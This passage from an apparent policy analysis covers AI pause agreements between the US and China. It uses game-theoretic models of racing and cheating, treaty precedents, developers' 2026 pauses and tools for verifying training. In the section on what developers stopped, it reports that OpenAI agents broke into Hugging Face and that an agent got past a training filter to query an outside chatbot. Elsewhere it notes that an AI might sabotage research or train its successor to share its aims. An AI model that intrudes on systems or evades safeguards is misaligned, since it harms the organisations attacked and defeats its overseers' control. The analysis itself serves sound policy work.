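The price also covers only the resources that inspections use, not the security risks they can create. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. An inspector who can check what a data centre is running may also learn where it is vulnerable or how its owner trains models.

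### Why does a pause become harder to keep?

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that begins in month 24 has 16 times as much computing power as one that begins on the first day. The follower could then close the gap with the leader's AI much faster, although the gap itself has not narrowed.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost per country |
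|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, after which the two countries would no longer choose to continue the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The agreement lasts only to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme after discovering cheating, and only to month 10.9 if it needs two.

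It also helps if the agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of a 36-month joint pause from 10 to 6.8 percent. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

These dates are illustrative, because no evidence supports the values given to survival and control or the price of monitoring. They also depend heavily on the risk of catastrophe. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the simulated scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather wait than join that race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is workable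 only from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed sprint carries a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only a few days.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. As long as chips accumulate during a pause, a follower that starts cheating later will catch up faster. The time available for an agreement also shrinks if the two countries are more alike. A follower with a quarter of the leader's research speed, which is close to China's position by the calculation above, could be held to an agreement until about month 8. If it had as much computing power as the leader, no agreement would work at the assumed price, even with the same six-month gap in capability.

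A leader might therefore try to lengthen its lead before negotiating. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against chip smuggling and distillation. It expects such a lead to help in engaging Chinese experts on AI safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise argues that a longer lead would provide time as well as leverage in negotiations. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lengthens catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

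But a stronger leader also has less to offer its rival. If both countries expect the leader to win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from the deal and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement ends in month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends in month 2.9. The model treats these two effects separately, so it can't show which would be larger. A leader could promise the follower a larger share of the benefits to get the extra time without making cheating more tempting. Gan's agreement lasts longer, to month 25.7, when the follower expects 55 percent of them.

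### What could a cheat do with a short lead?

Gan assumes that a follower gains complete control by overtaking the leader's frozen model, unless someone stops it in time. In the calibrated model, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but would then have nobody to copy. Even if the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, it would still reach the top-expert level first, in month 39.6. Deployment lag matters most here, because the follower wins only if it can make decisive use of its temporary lead before the leader catches up.

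Slow adoption and construction make that less likely. If overtaking the leader brought 90 percent of the control and the leader kept the rest, the payoff from undetected cheating would fall from 3.2 to about 2.9. With the other numbers unchanged, the countries could accept a response window of 4.1 months instead of 6.9, and the agreement would hold to month 31.8, the last month the game covers. If overtaking brought less than 78 percent of the control, cheating would yield less than keeping the agreement, and the countries would need no monitoring.

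The result is worse if overtaking brings between 78 and about 87 percent. The cheat still gains, but the leader loses so little that it would rather accept the loss than enter a dangerous race. Inspectors could then discover the secret programme without anyone responding. A moderate deployment lag could therefore weaken deterrence, even though a long one removes the temptation to cheat.

Even if industry took a long time to deploy advanced AI, a country that wanted to use secret AI for cyberattacks would still be tempted to break an agreement, because it could launch the attacks from chips it already had.

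### When would competing companies slow down?

Companies may slow down without a treaty if they fear a disaster that would ruin them all. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two profit-seeking firms would choose pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than is technically possible. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

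Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to one. The safety threshold is the level of AI capability that researchers and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Both firms face a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and fall at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

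In the simplest case, the risk is the same at every point above the threshold. In this case, Fudenberg and Koh find the following equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that neither firm wants to abandon on its own.

| Risk of disaster while above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Less than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between that and (1 − *g*)*α* | Both race, or both pace |
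| More than (1 − *g*)*α* | Both pace, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In a made-up example, a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 65 percent (*α* = 0.5) and lowers its rival's by about 26 percent (*β* = 0.3), and safety advances at half the racing speed. The two limits on the risk are then 10 and 25 percent a year. If the risk is below 10 percent, the firms gain more from the faster growth of racing than they would from the added safety of pacing. Above 25 percent, a leader benefits from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

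Between the limits, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can make that happen just by slowing down first. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The firm that slowed earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout.

Faster safety research lowers both limits. If safety advanced at 90 percent of the racing speed in the made-up example, the limits would fall to 2 and 5 percent, and much smaller dangers would be enough to make the firms hold back.

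However, the leader has to give up its lead. When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the other races until it catches up, and then both move at the speed of safety. In Gan's agreement, the leader and the follower both stop, so the leader keeps its lead. The firms in this model have no such agreement, and a leader far enough above the safety threshold would rather keep racing than wait for the other to catch up.

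### What changes if the firms can hide their models?

Fudenberg and Koh then add a release lag. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, a fixed time after building it. A firm can therefore cheat by racing in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival discovers this and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lead it never loses.

The longest lag at which the firms would still pace depends on the risk. The next table applies the paper's formula to the same made-up firms, assuming they discount future profits by 30 percent a year.

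| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest release lag at which both firms pace |
|---|---|
| 11 percent | 4 months |
| 12 percent | 8 months |
| 15 percent | 22 months |
| 20 percent | 55 months |
| 25 percent or more | No limit |

A six-month release lag would thus end restraint if the risk were 11 percent, but not if it were 12 percent. Nobody knows the risk this precisely, so two firms could easily disagree about whether their rival had a reason to cheat.

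This result depends on the assumption that a new system brings neither profit nor danger until its developer releases it, which doesn't fit advanced AI well. Gan, by contrast, includes a risk that arises while a developer trains a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows. AI Futures Project would apply a pause to internal models as well as released ones.

If the danger began during training, a firm that cheated would be exposed to it throughout the secret period, before it had anything to sell. In the made-up example, no firm would then gain from cheating at the risks in the table, whatever the release lag, provided that the firms also judged safety by their internal models. Hidden models would no longer be a problem for firms that understood the danger and took it seriously.

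Early benefits have the opposite effect. A developer can use an unreleased model to write software or speed up its next round of research, and a government could use one to find weaknesses in a rival's networks. The cheat would then pull further ahead during the secret period than Fudenberg and Koh assume. If the developer also underestimated the danger, it would see a large benefit and little downside. This case seems more worrying because the developer can observe an internal model's benefits directly, while a disaster may come without warning.

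As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing internal progress before release, for example through an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If the evaluator reported a secret advance within a month, a firm that took a year to release its models could cheat unobserved for one month instead of twelve. The evaluator would need access to the firm's best internal model and permission to tell the rival what it found.

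AI Futures Project proposes another rule, under which companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. If a company released the model during that period, the public would have access to it before the company could use it to build a successor. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims. An unreleased model would bring the company much less benefit during the wait, though auditors would have to decide which uses counted as AI research.

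### How does the expected prize affect the choice to race?

Deployment lag can also affect whether countries want to race in the first place. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, let two countries choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI. The first to succeed receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the added danger. Acceleration is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

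(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 40, and each country has an even chance of being first if both are careful. If one accelerates while its rival is careful, its chance rises to 80 percent, so it expects to gain 0.3 × 60 = 18. It expects to lose only 10 from the danger, so both countries accelerate. Each ends up with an expected 60, although each would have had 70 if both had been careful.

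A long deployment lag should raise the value of second place, because a follower that arrives six months late misses only a small part of a five-year transition. If being second is worth 80, a country that accelerates gains only 6 but loses 10, so if both countries are being careful, neither has a reason to accelerate. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too, so each country needs to be confident that the other is being careful.

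In this model, the outcome depends on the prize that governments expect, which may be larger or smaller than the real one. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage. Evidence that the advantage was brief could reduce the pressure to race, even if the technology stayed the same.

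Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same prize, which may not be true of the United States and China. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout industry and public services, not to achieve AGI. A country with that aim might value second place highly.

In this model, a race starts even if only one country believes the prize is large. Suppose country A thinks second place is worth 40 and country B thinks it is worth 80. A accelerates, so the danger is present whatever B does. Accelerating can then only improve B's chance of winning, so B accelerates too. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the added danger lowered B's expected payoff by more than 6 in this example, B would stay careful.

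In another version, the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. They have more reason to be careful if AGI seems distant and careful development pays well in the meantime. In the example with a prize of 40 for second place, careful development must bring only about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone if there is a 90 percent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, but 8 more if that chance is 50 percent. In practice, the faster developer may well earn more because it has better products to sell. The countries could then deter each other by threatening to accelerate permanently after any violation, but only if they could detect one.

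The model also combines the rewards of developing AGI with those of using it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a country might pursue the two as separate strategies. If a follower's own industry can adopt AI quickly, second place could be worth nearly as much as first, even while the leader's industry changes slowly.

### Which delays can a rival see?

Build-out lag is the most useful of the three delays for an agreement, because rivals can see it and it limits what a rival that cheats could gain from a new model. But finished data centres make an agreement harder to keep, because their owners can move chips from serving customers to training a new model, and a satellite image would show no difference. AI Futures Project therefore proposes putting auditors inside AI companies to check that, for example, at least 70 percent of computing power serves outside customers.

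The speed of construction also determines how quickly the response window shrinks. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, Gan's agreement lasts to month 10.9 instead of 18.9. A joint limit on new data centres could slow this growth, and inspectors could check it more easily than a limit on research. Both countries would lose some of the benefits of the AI they already have, and this loss isn't included in the model.

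Adoption lag is harder to observe. Surveys and sales figures give a rough idea of how far companies have changed, usually some months late, but armies and intelligence agencies publish much less. Slow adoption reduces the advantage of being first and so favours restraint. This effect probably weakens as a pause goes on, because firms and ministries would keep reorganising around the models they already had. After three years, they might be able to install a better one almost at once. A secret advance would then be more valuable than at the start of the pause, and the follower could also achieve it faster.

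Release lag undermines an agreement because it is hidden. A developer that keeps a model to itself for a year may have good reasons, such as testing it for dangers, but its rivals can't tell this from an attempt to get ahead. Publishing the model would resolve this doubt but would also help rivals copy it. An independent evaluator could instead report only how the model scored on agreed tests. Rivals would still learn that some new method had worked, but they would have to find it themselves.

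## What have companies and governments done with the time so far?

Deployment lag helps diplomacy only if governments can reach an agreement before the lag ends. The hypothetical cases of slow and fast conversion allowed 24 months for an agreement, which is optimistic by historical standards. The table shows how long two treaties took from the first serious proposal to the day they took effect.

| | First serious proposal | Signing | In force | Total |
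|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | More than 11 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Less than 6 years |

The totals depend on what counts as a serious proposal. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the United Nations in 1958 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not propose full draft treaties until 1965. The Montreal Protocol took more than 14 years if counted from 1974, when chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer.

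### Why the ozone treaty was quicker

The United States and the Soviet Union lost years on the nuclear treaty because the United States wanted to keep open the option of a NATO nuclear fleet that included West Germany, which the Soviet Union would not accept. Two followers caught up during the negotiations. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the finished treaty recognised both as nuclear powers.

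Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed international limits on CFCs in 1983. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986, after British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The negotiators finished in nine months, and the treaty took effect 25 months after the talks began. So a treaty can be negotiated and take effect in about 24 months once the danger is widely accepted and governments have done the groundwork.

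Few companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes, and it came out in favour of limits in 1986. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes DuPont's shift in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost access to trade in CFCs. Members at first agreed only to halve their consumption, and they tightened the limits later.

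Like the CFC industry, the AI industry is concentrated, with a handful of companies making the leading models and the chips. But AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell, and AI, unlike CFCs, could give a country power over its rivals.

Governments have reached agreements fastest when they left out whatever was hard to check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries had been deadlocked for years over inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests legal, and the ban took effect less than three months after the final talks opened in Moscow.

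### What the companies promised

Most of the record on AI so far consists of statements. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026 and was not binding. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

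The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Axios reported that within two days of the essay, Trump had dismissed guardrails and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Admitting evaluators is relatively easy, because a company can do it by itself. Coordinating on pace is harder, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, and Amodei's second step would probably need the government's approval.

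On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures concern how a company supervises itself, so a signatory could adopt all of them and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

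### What developers actually stopped

Several developers held back some of their work in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and press reports. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
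| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported August 31 |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Meta | Release of its Muse model | Delayed |

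Most of these decisions followed a loss of control or a security concern. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September another agent got past a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI was repairing its own safeguards, which is different from giving the rest of society time to adapt. It also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing the first pause.

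The evidence that training stopped comes mostly from the companies themselves. METR investigated how the agents behaved in the July attack, but that does not show whether training stopped at any data centre. No outside body appears to have published confirmation that it did, so there is still no clear example of verified restraint in frontier AI development.

### Rules with legal force

The binding rules mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

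Governments have been much more willing to restrict their rivals. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule targets Chinese organisations that rent computing power abroad because they cannot buy the chips. It could lengthen the American lead, but it does not slow American developers.

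### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

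Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the next meeting would take place by November. The two governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology. Trump wants to call it "super intelligence", and the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

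The United States and China left most of the substance of their AI talks for later. According to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, the two sides still had to settle what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one (华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it was not under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives this kind of example in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

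On November 10 Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. After returning to Washington, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", reversing his September position, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or give a date.

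Bessent also said that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firm because the governments left it out of their written statements, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. An officer might satisfy it by approving an order after two seconds' thought. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

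The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, was still proposing an agenda in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place, since press coverage up to early December seems to contain no account of it. The presidents did talk about AI in Shenzhen, but their remarks do not replace a working meeting on definitions and deadlines.

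Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their armed forces were also talking regularly, but a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude an AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He would need the support of both Washington and Beijing.

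Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly proposed a limit on AI development to the other. By the standard used for the two treaties, the process of agreeing on one has barely started.

### How much of a lead does a pause need?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is understandable, because a company that pauses while an equally advanced competitor continues may lose its influence without making anyone safer.

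Companies would rarely meet the condition in practice. The leading American companies are roughly level with one another, so if each waits for a significant lead of its own, none of them will pause, even when the country as a whole is far enough ahead to allow it.

Amodei asks for a year or two. By Gan's numbers, China would catch up 12 months into an American halt, so the United States could take the first year alone if all its leading companies stopped together. A second year would require China's consent, less copying or a longer lead, such as the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to secure.

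The AI Futures Project's Plan A has a longer timeline, with an agreement between the United States and China and a pause from 2035 to 2040. Nine years is a realistic time to negotiate a treaty, longer than the Montreal Protocol took and shorter than the nuclear one. The plan also depends less on anyone's lead, because both countries stop. But if AI can automate its own research before 2035, something other than the pause will have to slow it down until then. Sustaining the pause for five years would also require much cheaper inspections or a limit on new chips, since the agreement in Gan's central case lasts only 19 months.

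A lead in AI may also make a government more willing to discuss the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI, according to The Straits Times. But Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### What would inspectors check?

To verify a pause, inspectors would have to find the chips, see what they are running and test each developer's best model. The tools for these jobs are at very different stages of development.

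| What inspectors would check | Tool | State of the tool in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images of buildings and cooling | In use |
| Where chips are | Sales records and timed signals | Partly available |
| Whether chips are training a new model | On-site auditors and records made by the chips | Auditing is possible, chip records are still research |
| How capable an unreleased model is | Tests by outside evaluators | In use where developers consent |

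Timed signals can show how far away a chip could be, because no message travels faster than light. If a chip answers a trusted server within one millisecond, it is at most 150 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that checks location this way. China may not welcome it, because its internet regulator had questioned Nvidia that summer about possible back doors in its chips. A location check that reassures one government can look like spying to the other, so the two would probably have to design it together.

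Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a small random sample of chips and rerun short stretches of the declared training to see whether the results match. If one percent of the chips at a site were working on a secret model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The method fails if the secret chips are somewhere the inspectors don't know about.

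In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) are hopeful that several independent verification methods could eventually back one another up, but caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. On-site auditors could start much sooner. Evaluators already have access to some models that rivals can't see. Britain's AISI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But American evaluators have no comparable access to Chinese companies, nor do Chinese evaluators to American ones.

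### The case against slowing down

Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar. If AI could bring lasting power, every month of lead a democracy gives up makes it more likely that an authoritarian state will get that power first. This is a serious argument against a long halt by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a short pause, since two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and against a joint pause, since the leader keeps its place.

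Trump's objection is broader. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, though he also said the technology needed watching. Members of Congress are also divided. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called the same month for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

Others suspect the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. He had a point about the incentives, whatever Anthropic's intentions. A freeze at today's level would keep today's leaders ahead, and an embedded evaluator would take up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of OpenAI's. But this is mainly an objection to badly designed rules. A limit that applied only to the most advanced models would let smaller companies catch up, as the trailing firm does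 in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

There is precedent for the fear of cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors to find it. Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was easier to detect because the banned gases drift to monitoring stations thousands of kilometres away. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

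A training run leaves no such trace except the heat and power demand of its data centre. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research uses only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. For a leader of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, that would be about 35,000 H100-equivalents. They would need roughly 30 megawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or 75 megawatts at that of Huawei's Horinger site. A satellite could spot a single new building that uses that much power, but a government could divide the chips among several ordinary data centres that already serve customers.
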